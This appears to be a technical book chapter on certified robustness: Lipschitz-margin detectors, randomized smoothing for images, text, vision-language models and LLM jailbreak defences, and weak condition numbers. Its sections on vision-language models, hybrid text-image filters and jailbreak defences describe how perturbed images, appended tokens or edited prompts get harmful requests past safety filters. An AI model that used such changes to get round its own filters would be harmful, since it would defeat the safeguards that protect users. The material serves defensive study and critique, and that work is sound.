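Many companies use pretrained classifiers that they cannot rebuild as 1-Lipschitz networks. In *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector that rejects suspicious inputs. The goal is to reject every input that an attacker has pushed across the decision boundary with a change of length at most $\epsilon$.

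The Lipschitz certificate leads to such a rule. If an attacker moves a clean input $x$ to $\hat x$ and flips the decision, the gap between the two labels must first shrink to zero and then open in the other direction. The total change in the gap is at least $M(x)+M(\hat x)$, and it cannot exceed $\sqrt2L\epsilon$. Therefore

$$M(\hat x)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon-M(x)\le\sqrt2\,L\,\epsilon.$$

A detector that rejects every input with a margin of at most $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ catches every successful attack within the budget, but it also rejects clean inputs with margins that small.

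Zhang and colleagues tested this rule on a 1-Lipschitz network for CIFAR-10. At a budget of 0.3, the rule caught every attack and rejected 31.5 percent of clean images. A detector that rejected images with a certified radius below 0.3 also caught every attack but rejected 59.0 percent of clean images. If both detectors use the same constant, a margin below $\sqrt2L\epsilon$ and a certified radius below $\epsilon$ are the same condition, so the difference must come from how the radii were calculated rather than from the new rule.

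For ordinary pretrained networks, where no useful global constant is available, Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one. Their simpler detector runs a 10-step attack on the incoming input $z$, looking for a nearby input $z'$ that lowers the margin as much as possible. Write $q(z)$ for the margin of the label the network gives to $z$, and $q(z')$ for the same label's lead at $z'$, which is negative if the label has changed. The detector estimates the slope as $L'=(q(z)-q(z'))/(\sqrt2\,\epsilon)$ and rejects the input if

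$$q(z)+q(z')\le\sqrt2\,L'\,\epsilon.$$

Substituting the estimate turns the right side into $q(z)-q(z')$, and the condition becomes $q(z')\le0$. The Lipschitz constant cancels out, so the detector rejects an input if its own attack reaches the boundary within the budget.

This rule is sensible because an attacked input lies within $\epsilon$ of a clean input with a different label, so a perfect search would always find a flip. A 10-step attack is imperfect but usually succeeds. The simpler detector caught all the tested attacks on a CIFAR-10 network and at least 97 percent of those on a vision transformer for ImageNet, taking about 0.2 seconds per ImageNet image. On ImageNet, attackers who knew about the detector and tried to make the wrong label win by as much as possible got past it in at most 2.8 percent of attempts.

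The detector's weakness is that it rejects many clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, it rejected 29.5 percent of clean images at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7 percent at a budget of 0.5. Each rejection means that the search reached the boundary, so at least those shares of the test images lie that close to it. For the vision transformer, the rejection rates were 2.8 percent at 0.1 and 25.0 percent at 1.0.

Zhang and colleagues also report that 76.4 percent of the successful attacks on the CIFAR-10 network at a budget of 0.1 were "formally certified" as well as rejected. An attack counts as certified if the estimated slope $L'$ is at least $(M(\hat x)+M(x))/(\sqrt2\,\|\hat x-x\|)$. Checking this condition requires the clean input $x$, which researchers have in an experiment but a defender does not have in deployment, so users cannot rely on it to certify a particular input.

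To reject fewer clean inputs at the same budget, the detector needs a classifier whose decision boundary lies farther from them. Zhang and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network on attacked images and tested a more elaborate version of the detector, which rejects every input the simpler version rejects and occasionally others. At a budget of 0.5, the share of clean images rejected fell from 93.6 to 32.2 percent, and the detector still caught at least 99 percent of attacks.

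## Certifying a decision with randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing replaces the original network, called the base classifier, with a new classifier whose decisions provably change slowly, so it does not need a Lipschitz constant for the original network. Because it treats the base classifier as a black box, it works for any architecture and size.

The smoothed classifier makes many noisy copies of the input, runs the base classifier on each and returns the most frequent verdict. The noise is Gaussian: every coordinate receives an independent random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. Write $p$ for the probability that the base classifier gives the winning verdict on a noisy copy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no change of Euclidean length below

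$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can flip the smoothed decision. $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. With $\sigma=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, the certified radius is $0.5\times2.33$, or about 1.16.

Nobody can compute $p$ exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. Cohen and colleagues use 100 noisy copies to guess the winning verdict and 100,000 fresh ones to find a lower bound on $p$ that is wrong with probability at most 0.001. The second batch has to be fresh because the winning verdict's lead in the first may be partly due to luck. If the lower bound exceeds ½, the procedure returns the verdict and the radius, and otherwise it abstains.

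### Why the certificate holds

Suppose the smoothed verdict is "block", and let $A$ be the set of inputs that the base classifier blocks. A noisy copy of $x$ lands in $A$ with probability at least $p > 1/2$. An attacker who changes the input by $\delta$ shifts the distribution of noisy copies by $\delta$. We need to know how much this shift can lower the probability of landing in $A$.

Compare $A$ with the half-space

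$$H=\{z:\ \delta\cdot(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|\,\Phi^{-1}(p)\},$$

whose flat edge is perpendicular to $\delta$. A noisy copy of $x$ lands in $H$ with probability exactly $p$. For any point $z$, the density of the shifted cloud divided by that of the original cloud is

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{2\,\delta\cdot(z-x)-\|\delta\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

This ratio grows as $z$ moves in the direction of $\delta$, so it equals a constant $k$ on the edge of $H$, is smaller than $k$ inside $H$, and is larger than $k$ outside.

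Before the shift, $A$ has at least as much probability as $H$, so the part of $A$ outside $H$ has at least as much as the part of $H$ outside $A$. The shift multiplies the probability of the first part by at least $k$ and that of the second by at most $k$. So $A$ still has at least as much probability as $H$ after the shift.

The shift moves the cloud a distance $\|\delta\|$ towards the edge of $H$, which lowers the probability of $H$ from $p$ to exactly $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\|\delta\|/\sigma)$. If $\|\delta\|<\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$, this probability is still more than ½, so "block" keeps its majority.

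The proof needs no assumptions about the shape of $A$, so the method works for any network. The formula also gives the largest radius that can be certified from $p$ alone, because a base classifier that blocks exactly the inputs in $H$ has the same $p$, and its smoothed decision flips just beyond that radius.

The same argument works for every value of $p$, so the score $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$ changes by at most $\|\delta\|$ when the input changes by $\delta$. In other words, the score is 1-Lipschitz. Its threshold is zero, so the decision condition number of the smoothed classifier is at most $\|x\|/(\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p))$.

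### When the radius equals the boundary distance

If the base classifier's boundary is flat and lies at distance $d$ from the input, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters. That component is a normal number with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a noisy copy keeps its verdict unless the component carries it more than $d$ towards the boundary. Therefore

$$p=\Phi(d/\sigma)\qquad\text{and}\qquad \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)=d.$$

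For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the boundary distance at any noise level. The linear probe from earlier had a boundary distance of 4. With $\sigma=2$, 97.7 percent of noisy copies get the same verdict as the input. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.977)$ is 2, the radius is $2 \times 2 = 4$. Smoothing also leaves a linear classifier's verdicts unchanged, because most noisy copies fall on the same side of the boundary as the input.

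When the boundary is curved, the certified radius can differ from the distance to the boundary. Suppose the base classifier blocks everything inside a circle of radius 1 and allows the rest, and the input is at the centre. The boundary distance is 1. With $\sigma=0.5$, 86.5 percent of noisy copies stay inside the circle and the certified radius is only 0.55. With $\sigma=1$, only 39 percent stay inside, so the smoothed classifier allows the input, even though it is the blocked input farthest from the base classifier's boundary.

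### The certificate belongs to the smoothed classifier

The radius can also be much larger than the distance from the input to the base classifier's boundary. Suppose the input is the number 0, and the base classifier allows only numbers between 1 and 1.001 and numbers above 3. A change of just over 1 then turns "block" into "allow".

With $\sigma=1$, a noisy copy lands above 3 with probability 0.00135 and in the sliver with probability 0.00024. The base classifier therefore blocks 99.84 percent of copies, and the certified radius is about 2.95. That certificate is correct, because the smoothed decision flips only when the input is almost at 3. At 1.0005, in the middle of the sliver, the base classifier allows the input, but the smoothed classifier blocks it with a radius of about 1.99.

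Random noise hardly ever lands in the sliver, but an attacker can aim for it. Weak condition numbers are designed to exclude a small fraction of perturbation directions, so they leave out such rare cases. The certificate covers only the smoothed filter, so a company has to run that version on every message, not just in the laboratory. If the sliver is a legitimate exception, such as a harmless phrase that resembles a dangerous one, smoothing also removes a correct verdict.

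### How many samples a radius needs

Even if all the noisy copies agree, a finite sample cannot prove that $p$ equals 1. If the true probability is $p$, then $n$ copies all agree with probability $p^n$. With a permitted failure probability of $\alpha$, the best available lower bound is therefore $\alpha^{1/n}$, and the radius cannot exceed $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\alpha^{1/n})$. For $\alpha=0.001$ the limits are:

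| Noisy copies, all agreeing | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |

Reaching $4\sigma$ takes about 218,000 copies and reaching $5\sigma$ takes about 24 million, so in practice a larger radius requires more noise.

The failure probability applies to each certificate separately. Among 10,000 certified inputs, up to about ten could have a radius that is too large, and the procedure does not identify which ones.

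Everyday use needs fewer noisy copies than certification, but the vote among them may be too close to decide, in which case the classifier abstains. Cohen and colleagues found that, on ImageNet with $\sigma=0.25$, the classifier abstained on 12 percent of images with 100 copies and on 1 percent with 10,000. They also point out that an attacker can cause abstentions without leaving the certified radius, by moving the input to where the vote is nearly tied. A safety filter therefore needs a rule for abstentions, because the certificate does not protect a filter that lets those messages through.

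### The price in accuracy and computation

More noise destroys more information. The table gives Cohen and colleagues' results on ImageNet, with the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | σ | Accuracy without a radius requirement | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 67% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 57% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 44% | 12% |

At radius 1, this 2019 classifier has a higher certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt of 2026, which reached 22.4 percent. But LipNeXt's certificate is certain and takes only one forward pass. Smoothing took 100,000 passes per photograph, or 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time, and its accuracy figures come from a sample of 500 photographs.

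An ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images because it wasn't trained on them. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images from the start, which takes a lot of compute for a large model. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) describes denoised smoothing as the practical alternative. A second network removes most of the noise before the image reaches the classifier. The proof still applies because it holds for any base classifier, including a denoiser followed by a classifier.

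Smoothing works well in high dimensions for the Euclidean norm, because the number of coordinates does not appear in the formula for the radius and larger images tolerate more noise before their content becomes unrecognizable. Certifying a decision in the maximum norm is much harder. Cohen and colleagues proved that the changes one can certify from Gaussian noise and the vote shares alone form exactly a Euclidean ball. If an attacker may change each of $D$ coordinates by up to $t$, the total Euclidean change can be $t\sqrt D$, so a Euclidean radius $R$ certifies only $t=R/\sqrt D$.

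A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, and the square root of that is 388. To certify changes of 8 brightness levels out of 255 in every coordinate, we would need a Euclidean radius of about 12.2. With 100,000 copies, this requires $\sigma$ of at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white and too much noise for any classifier to recognize the photograph. Cohen and colleagues suspected that other kinds of noise would suit other norms, and researchers have since developed several, but the factor $\sqrt D$ is unavoidable with Gaussian noise.

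### Smoothing text

For text, researchers delete, mask or replace words at random, because Gaussian noise can't be added to words. The certified radius is then a number of edits.

Take a filter that shows the base classifier only 10 words of a 100-word message, chosen at random each time, and masks the rest. If an attacker replaces one word, the base classifier doesn't see the replacement in 90 percent of the copies, so at least those verdicts stay the same. In general, if the message has $n$ words, the filter shows $k$ of them and the attacker replaces $r$, the replacements stay hidden with probability

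$$h=\binom{n-r}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}.$$

The winning share $p$ can fall by at most $1-h$, so the decision cannot change if $p-(1-h)>½$. Since $p$ is at most 1, this requires $h$ to exceed ½. In the example, $h$ is 0.52 for six replacements and 0.47 for seven, so the method can certify the decision against at most six replacements.

Now suppose the filter shows 70 of the 100 words, so a single replaced word appears in 70 percent of the copies. A base classifier that reverses its decision whenever that word is visible would reverse the majority, so the vote shares cannot certify even one edit. A majority vote can certify a word replacement only if the filter hides more than half of the message.

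*AdaptDel* deletes words instead of masking them. Two messages of different lengths can become the same text after deletions, so the certificate also covers insertions and deletions by the attacker. Earlier methods deleted the same share of words from every text, but AdaptDel deletes a larger share from long texts because they usually contain enough repetition to remain recognizable. A variant, AdaptDel+, tunes the share for each range of lengths. The table compares AdaptDel+ with deleting a fixed 90 percent of words. The radius is the average number of word edits the certificate covers, with misclassified texts counted as zero.

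| Task | Accuracy without smoothing | Fixed rate: accuracy | Fixed rate: radius | AdaptDel+: accuracy | AdaptDel+: radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of reviews (Yelp) | 69.3% | 58.6% | 0.75 | 56.2% | 0.77 |
| Positive or negative film reviews (IMDB) | 93.5% | 88.3% | 2.35 | 88.1% | 2.77 |
| Spam or legitimate email (SpamAssassin) | 98.0% | 97.8% | 5.03 | 96.9% | 12.35 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.2% | 98.2% | 4.94 | 95.1% | 10.69 |

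The fixed-rate averages of about 5 are close to the limit of 6, so the rate was limiting them. On email, AdaptDel+ gains seven edits and loses less than one point of accuracy, probably because a spam message contains signs of spam in many places. Star ratings depend on subtler differences in meaning, and accuracy on them falls 13 points with a radius below one edit. Certification took about two seconds per text on an A100 graphics processor, with 5,000 noisy copies and a permitted failure probability of 0.05.

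Spam filtering is a modest safety decision, and these are the most convincing text certificates so far. But twelve edits amount to only about 5 percent of an average email in this collection, and a spammer who rewrites the message from scratch makes far more.

*CluCERT* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) replaces words with synonyms, so the model sees readable sentences instead of fragments. It groups the variants by meaning and keeps only the largest group for the vote. With ChatGPT-3.5 as the base model and 1,000 variants per text, the average radius was 1.58 word substitutions for film reviews, 3.51 for news topics and 1.16 for mathematical word problems. Plain masking gave 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80 for the same tasks. In separate tests with Vicuna, an open model, the method classified 91.0 percent of the film reviews and 84.3 percent of the news articles correctly.

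These radii are estimates, because the argument for them has gaps. The formula contains a factor for how often the verdict changes when the model's input includes an altered word. A certificate must use the worst-case value of this factor, but Wang and colleagues set it equal to $p$ by assuming that whether the input includes an altered word is independent of the verdict. The proof also requires that two texts become identical once the words in which they differ are hidden. Blank masks guarantee this, but synonyms don't, because a synonym depends on the word it replaces. Finally, the method shortens each text to its most important words and counts substitutions in the shortened text, but an attacker edits the full text.

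### Chatbots that look at images

A vision-language model takes an image and a text prompt and writes a reply. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who makes a harmful request and alters the accompanying image so that the model complies. The alteration is limited in Euclidean length, and the attacker cannot change the text.

To smooth the decision, they add noise to the image, collect one reply per noisy copy and let a second language model judge each reply harmful or harmless. The majority judgement is the verdict. They tested LLaVA 1.6 with Gemma 2 as the judge, $\sigma=0.5$ and up to 10,000 copies.

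Seferis and colleagues report radii as fractions of the radius at 10,000 copies, and describe the average radius as similar to that of image classifiers. The sampling limit caps this average at about 1.6. With 100 copies, they obtained roughly half of the radius at 10,000 and lost about 15 percent of the certified accuracy. The sampling limit gives about the same ratio when nearly all copies agree (1.50σ with 100 copies against 3.20σ with 10,000). Certification on four A100 processors took 2.8 seconds with 100 copies and 38 seconds with 1,000. For one of the four prompts they plot, the model gave mostly harmful replies to the noisy images, so there was no harmless verdict to certify.

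The judge makes mistakes, which affect the vote. If it misjudges a share $\varepsilon$ of replies in both directions, and calls a share $q$ harmless, the true harmless share is

$$p=\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}.$$

For $q$ above ½ and $\varepsilon$ below ½, $p$ is at least $q$, so Seferis and colleagues conclude that one can safely ignore the errors. This conclusion depends on the errors being equally common in both directions. Suppose a judge misses 10 percent of harmful replies and never misjudges a harmless one. If 45 percent of the replies are harmless, the judge calls 50.5 percent of them all harmless, so the majority verdict is wrong.

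They also describe the radius as a lower bound for "the original VLM", but the sliver example shows that this is wrong. The original model answers once, from the user's unaltered image, and its answer isn't put to a vote. Even with smoothing, one noisy copy in ten produces a harmful reply if $p=0.9$, so the operator has to make sure that the user receives a reply from one of the other nine. The certificate doesn't cover a reworded request or a different image. Seferis and colleagues regard finding a suitable kind of noise for prompts as an open problem.

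### Changing text and image together

*Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can change both the text and the image. Its filter, LLaVA-Guard, classifies a pair of text and image as safe or unsafe. The attacker may append up to $d$ tokens to the text and change the image by a Euclidean distance of up to $\epsilon$ to get an unsafe pair past the filter.

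Separate certificates for text and image do not cover changes to both at once. A change to the image might lower the share of "unsafe" votes from 90 to 60 percent, and so might a change to the text. Either change alone leaves a majority for "unsafe", but the two together might remove it. Delattre and colleagues therefore calculate the worst case for both changes together, using the density comparison from the proof above with a combined ratio for text and image.

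They tested the method on hateful memes whose text and image each look harmless alone. From 400 such memes they kept the 100 for which at least one method gave a non-trivial certificate. The average certified image radius was 3.76 when the attacker could also append one token, and the average text budget was 3.07 tokens. Smoothing the image alone gave a radius of 3.99, so covering one appended token reduces the radius by only 0.23.

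These radii are so large because the filter does not take a majority vote. It flags a pair as unsafe if more than 0.0046 percent of noisy copies look unsafe, or about one in 22,000. For a threshold $\tau$, the image radius is

$$\sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\Phi^{-1}(\tau)\right),$$

and this $\tau$ alone contributes $3.91\sigma$. The text certificate depends on it as well. The noise replaces each appended token with probability 0.25, so an appended token survives in most copies, and a majority vote could not certify even one.

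The smoothed filter flags a harmless post if the base classifier wrongly flags one in 20,000 of its noisy copies, though it is reasonable for a filter to take a single alarm seriously. Clearing a post is also slow, because an operator needs about 100,000 copies without an alarm to show with 99 percent confidence that the share of unsafe copies is below the threshold. When smoothing only the image, Delattre and colleagues needed about 156 seconds for 10,000 copies on an H100 processor. At that speed, clearing one post would take 26 minutes. Their full joint certificate took about 500 seconds per example.

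Certified accuracy falls quickly as the attacker is allowed to make more changes. For image changes of length 0.5 and three appended tokens, it was 38 percent with $\sigma=0.5$ and 36 percent with $\sigma=1$. With five or more tokens, hardly any certificates remained. When the attacker could replace or insert tokens anywhere, the average text budget dropped to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues attribute this to the prompts, since changing one or two tokens is often enough to make an unsafe prompt safe.

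The certificates cover only "unsafe" verdicts, so they don't stop an attacker from getting a harmless post blocked. They also don't cover longer additions to the text or a substituted image. The setting is narrow, since only 7.5 percent of the 1,680 examples in a broader benchmark were unsafe purely because of the combination of text and image.

### A defence for language models with impossible radii

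*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang et al., 2026) applies masking to a chatbot's decision to refuse or comply. The attacker may edit up to $R$ tokens of the user's message but cannot change the system prompt, which contains the operator's fixed instructions. The defence makes many copies of the message, hides a random part of each, and takes a majority vote over the resulting decisions. Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned the base model, Llama-3-8B, on messages with hidden tokens so that it could still recognize a harmful request.

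They recommend keeping 70 percent of the tokens. At that setting, they report that the success rate of one strong attack fell from 84.2 to 1.2 percent, while accuracy on harmless tasks was 94.1 percent, compared with 96.5 percent without the defense. They also report a certified accuracy of 89.4 percent and an average certified radius of 14.6 tokens.

The certified figures cannot be right. A majority vote certifies no edits when the model sees 70 percent of the tokens in each copy, as the 100-word example showed. The error is visible in the central theorem. Its proof derives the correct condition, that the winner's lead over the other verdict must exceed $2-2h$, but the theorem and the algorithm give $1-2h$. Even the misprinted condition allows at most 7 edits with the 100,000 copies that Cheng and colleagues used.

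The next table compares the reported median radii with the largest radii that the correct condition allows. The last column is the model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning.

| Tokens kept | Reported median radius | Largest possible radius | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 6 | 34.2% |
| 20% | 24 | 3 | 48.6% |
| 30% | 21 | 1 | 56.1% |
| 50% | 15 | 0 | 65.8% |
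| 70% | 8 | 0 | 67.9% |

A correct certificate for three edits would therefore lower MMLU accuracy by about 20 points, and one for six edits would lower it to not far above the 25 percent expected from guessing. The proof also applies only when the original and edited messages have the same length, so it covers substitutions but not the insertions and deletions that the threat model includes.

The drop in attack success does not depend on the theorem and may well be real. But as with any uncertified defence, it is evidence only about the attacks Cheng and colleagues tried.

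*Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) adds a second stage that repairs the damage random edits do to a prompt, to keep the model helpful as well as harmless. A repair stage can raise $p$, but if it works only from the words that remain, it cannot raise $h$. Under a majority vote, the limits in the table would still apply.

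## Worst-case change, random change and how many inputs lie near the boundary

The distance to the boundary describes only the worst-case change. A random change of the same length almost never reaches the boundary, and in high dimensions even a much longer one usually doesn't.

Suppose a linear probe takes inputs with 4,096 coordinates, and one input lies at distance 1 from its boundary. Someone who knows the weights can flip the decision with a change of length just over 1. If Gaussian noise with $\sigma=0.25$ is added to every coordinate instead, each squared noise value averages 0.0625 and the 4,096 of them add up to about 256, so the noise typically has length about 16.

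As in randomized smoothing with a flat boundary, only the noise perpendicular to the boundary can flip the decision, because the rest moves the input parallel to the boundary. The perpendicular noise is normally distributed with standard deviation 0.25, and it flips the decision only if it exceeds 1, which is four standard deviations. The probability of this is $\Phi(-4)\approx0.00003$, or about one in 32,000.

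### How far a random change has to go

In 4,096 dimensions, a step of length 1 in a random direction typically moves us only about 1/64 (one over the square root of 4,096) towards or away from a flat boundary. To reach a boundary at distance 1, we therefore have to travel about 64 along a random line. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that in $d$ dimensions the length needed is of the order of $\sqrt d$ times the distance to the boundary.

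An attacker with partial control receives $m$ random directions and may combine them in any amounts. The best combination points as directly at the boundary as those directions allow, with a component toward it of about $\sqrt{m/d}$, so the attacker needs a change about $\sqrt{d/m}$ times the boundary distance. In 4,096 dimensions, having 41 random directions reduces this factor from 64, the value for random noise, to 10. An attacker who controls 1 percent of the dimensions is therefore much closer to the worst case, where the factor is 1, than to random noise.

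These results are for flat boundaries. A sphere of radius $R$ bends away from its tangent plane by about $s^2/(2R)$ over a distance $s$. Over a distance of 64, the bend is about $2048/R$, which is small compared with the original distance of 1 only if $R$ is much larger than 2,048. Fawzi and colleagues measure curvature by the largest ball that fits on either side of the boundary at each point, and prove that the same square-root rule holds if the smallest of these balls is big enough. Their condition is very cautious. For a guarantee with 80 percent probability, it requires a radius of about 1,000 for the attacker with 41 directions and about 22 million for a single random direction.

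This condition is hard to check for a real network, but the rule fits well. Fawzi and colleagues tested four image networks on 1,000 images each, with $m$ as small as 1 percent of $d$. The changes needed to alter a network's label were on average between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. In one demonstration, a pattern made from copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" in different sizes and positions changed a network's label to "pineapple", even though the pattern was too faint to see.

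### Accurate classifiers that withstand noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain how a classifier can be accurate, resistant to noise and easy to attack at the same time. In their simplest model, each of two classes fills a ball of radius 1. The centres are $2\epsilon$ apart and the boundary is the flat surface halfway between them. Even if $\epsilon$ is small and the balls overlap heavily, the classifier can make few errors, because in high dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any plane through its centre. Nearly every point of each class is therefore about $\epsilon$ from the boundary, on the correct side.

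With $\epsilon=0.05$ and 10,000 dimensions, the bounds imply an error rate below two in a million. They also imply that an attacker can flip at least 99.999 percent of points with a change of length 0.1. If both classes are uniform, random noise drawn from a ball of radius 1 causes an error in only about one case in 5,000, although its typical length is 20 times the typical distance to the boundary.

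This effect depends on the gap between the data and the boundary. Sutton and colleagues also consider two half-balls that meet along their flat faces, with the boundary between them. Points then lie at all distances from the boundary down to zero, and the share of decisions that noise flips does not shrink as the dimension grows. With noise from a ball of radius 1, that share approaches one quarter. So a small gap can make a classifier look stable in random tests without making it hard to attack.

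They tested real networks by finding an attack on each image along a single gradient direction, then trying 2,000 random changes up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long as the attack. The table gives results on test images. For the first three datasets, each network separated two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. The last three columns show the share of attackable images that at least one random change flipped.

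| Images | Coordinates | Accuracy | Attackable | Up to 2 times | Up to 5 times | Up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 95.8% | 90.0% | 0.2% | 2.6% | 40.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 99.4% | 53.0% | 0.1% | 13.4% | 57.4% |
| Traffic signs | 2,700 | 98.5% | 77.0% | 0.4% | 5.1% | 36.1% |
| ImageNet, ResNet50 | 150,528 | 70.8% | 94.2% | – | – | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 150,528 | 66.5% | 97.1% | – | – | 1.4% |

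The pattern fits the theory, but the numbers do not fit a flat boundary at the distance of the attack. With such a boundary, a random change up to 10 times as long as the attack would flip a CIFAR-10 decision about once in 66 million tries, so 2,000 tries should succeed for about 0.003 percent of images, not the observed 41 percent. The most likely reason is that the attacks were longer than necessary. In the earlier comparison of search methods, a search along one gradient gave CIFAR-10 distances 1.7 times the best known. An error of that size would explain the result, though curved boundaries may also contribute.

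In the CIFAR-10 experiments, training on noisy images greatly reduced accuracy and left the networks about as easy to attack.

When noise of a fixed length is used to look for flips in the original classifier, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension. Sutton and colleagues conclude the same about methods that certify robustness with random noise, but this does not hold for randomized smoothing. Smoothing certifies a different classifier, and it fixes the noise per coordinate, so the total length of the noise grows with the dimension. In the 4,096-dimensional example, 100,000 noisy copies would include about three flips. The smoothing formula then certifies a radius of about 0.91, close to the true distance of 1.

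### Condition numbers that leave out rare directions

Numerical analysts found the same gap between worst-case and typical changes long before neural networks. Gaussian elimination, the standard way to solve linear equations, can in theory magnify rounding errors enormously, but it rarely does in practice. James Wilkinson reportedly said that anyone unlucky enough to see this happen "has already been run over by a bus." *Wilkinson's bus* (Lotz and Noferini, 2019) bases a definition on this remark.

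Lotz and Noferini's main example is a 4×4 matrix whose entries are linear functions of a variable $x$. Its determinant is zero for every $x$, and its rank is 3 except at $x=1$, where it falls to 2. This makes 1 its only finite eigenvalue. An arbitrarily small change to the coefficients can produce a matrix whose eigenvalues are all far from 1, so the condition number is infinite. Yet when they ran MATLAB's standard eigenvalue routine, one of the four numbers it returned matched the true eigenvalue to 16 digits. The other three were meaningless.

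To explain this, they look at one direction of change at a time. For data $D$ and a direction $E$, the directional sensitivity is

$$\sigma_E=\lim_{\epsilon\to0}\frac{\|f(D+\epsilon E)-f(D)\|}{\epsilon\,\|E\|}.$$

The ordinary condition number is a worst case over all directions. The weak condition number draws $E$ at random and ignores a share $\delta$ of the outcomes:

$$\kappa_w(\delta)=\inf\{\,y:\ \Pr(\sigma_E<y)\ge1-\delta\,\}.$$

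In other words, it is a quantile. With $\delta=0.01$, it is the level that the sensitivity stays below in 99 percent of directions.

For the example matrix, Lotz and Noferini prove that $\kappa_w(\delta)<2.15/\delta$ for small $\delta$. A change of size $10^{-16}$ therefore moves the eigenvalue by at most about $2\times10^{-10}$ in all but one in a million directions. The sensitivity is at most 12.2 in at least half of all directions. The average sensitivity is infinite because sensitivity grows so fast near the rare bad directions, so averaging would not have explained the accurate result.

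Lezeau and Lotz suggest a weak condition number for classifiers. Let $v$ be a random direction, and let $\Delta(x;v)$ be the distance from $x$ to the first tie in that direction, or infinity if there is none. The weak condition number is the smallest value that $\|x\|/\Delta(x;v)$ exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. They only define it, but we can calculate it for a flat boundary.

Suppose the input in the 4,096-dimensional example has length 50, so its decision condition number is 50. In 99 percent of directions, the boundary is at least 27.5 away or is never reached, so the weak condition number at $\delta=0.01$ is 1.8. At $\delta=10^{-6}$ it is 3.7. The decision looks almost perfectly conditioned by this measure, even though a 2 percent change in the input can flip it.

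*Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) uses noise levels instead of directions. The persistence of an input is the largest noise level $\sigma$ up to which at least a chosen share of noisy copies, usually 70 percent, keep the input's label. At 70 percent, the persistence for a flat boundary is 1.91 times the boundary distance in any number of dimensions, so both measures rank inputs in the same order. They differ when a thin sliver of another label near the input shortens the boundary distance but hardly affects the persistence.

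Bell and colleagues found that, for large networks on MNIST and ImageNet, images altered by an attack had much lower persistence than natural images. Low persistence may therefore be a sign that someone has tampered with an input. But high persistence does not mean that an untouched input is hard to attack.

### When it is safe to ignore rare directions

Lotz and Noferini acknowledge that rounding errors are not random, but they argue that accumulated errors would need "a very good reason" to point in one of the few bad directions. There is usually no such reason in the case of sensor noise, compression or accidental typing errors, so a weak condition number is an appropriate measure for them if $\delta$ is small enough.

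How small the flip probability must be depends on how many decisions the system makes and what they are about. If a system handles a billion messages a day, and every message lies close enough to the boundary to have a 0.00003 probability of flipping, about 30,000 verdicts will change each day. A spam filter can tolerate far more errors than a filter for requests about making pathogens.

An attacker has a reason to choose a bad direction. If the boundary is flat, one gradient gives the shortest way across, so the direction's rarity offers no protection. An attacker without access to the gradient can still try random changes. If each has a probability of about 0.00003 of flipping the decision, about 22,000 independent attempts give an even chance of at least one flip. If a system allows unlimited retries, an evaluator who ignores a share $\delta$ of changes is ignoring changes that someone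 will eventually make.

An attacker may have to search for a long time to find a change that pushes an input well past the boundary, but other attackers can then copy it. In the two-ball model, Sutton and colleagues prove that such a change also flips nearly all other inputs of the same class. With 10,000 dimensions, pushing the first input 0.1 past the boundary is enough.

For a safety decision that someone wants to defeat, the right measure is therefore the ordinary distance to the boundary, restricted to changes the attacker can make. The weak condition number may still be useful alongside it. If the ordinary condition number is high and the weak one is low, accidental changes are unlikely to flip the decision, but an attacker could easily do so. If both are high, the filter will be unreliable even for users with no bad intentions.

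### Natural changes have preferred directions

Accidental changes are not always equally likely in every direction. In *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations*, Scher and Trügler (2022) argue that the distance to the nearest input with a different label is therefore not a valid measure of robustness to natural changes. They imagine an insurance company whose model rejects an applicant. If the applicant challenges the decision, the company would like to show that slightly different data would have led to the same result.

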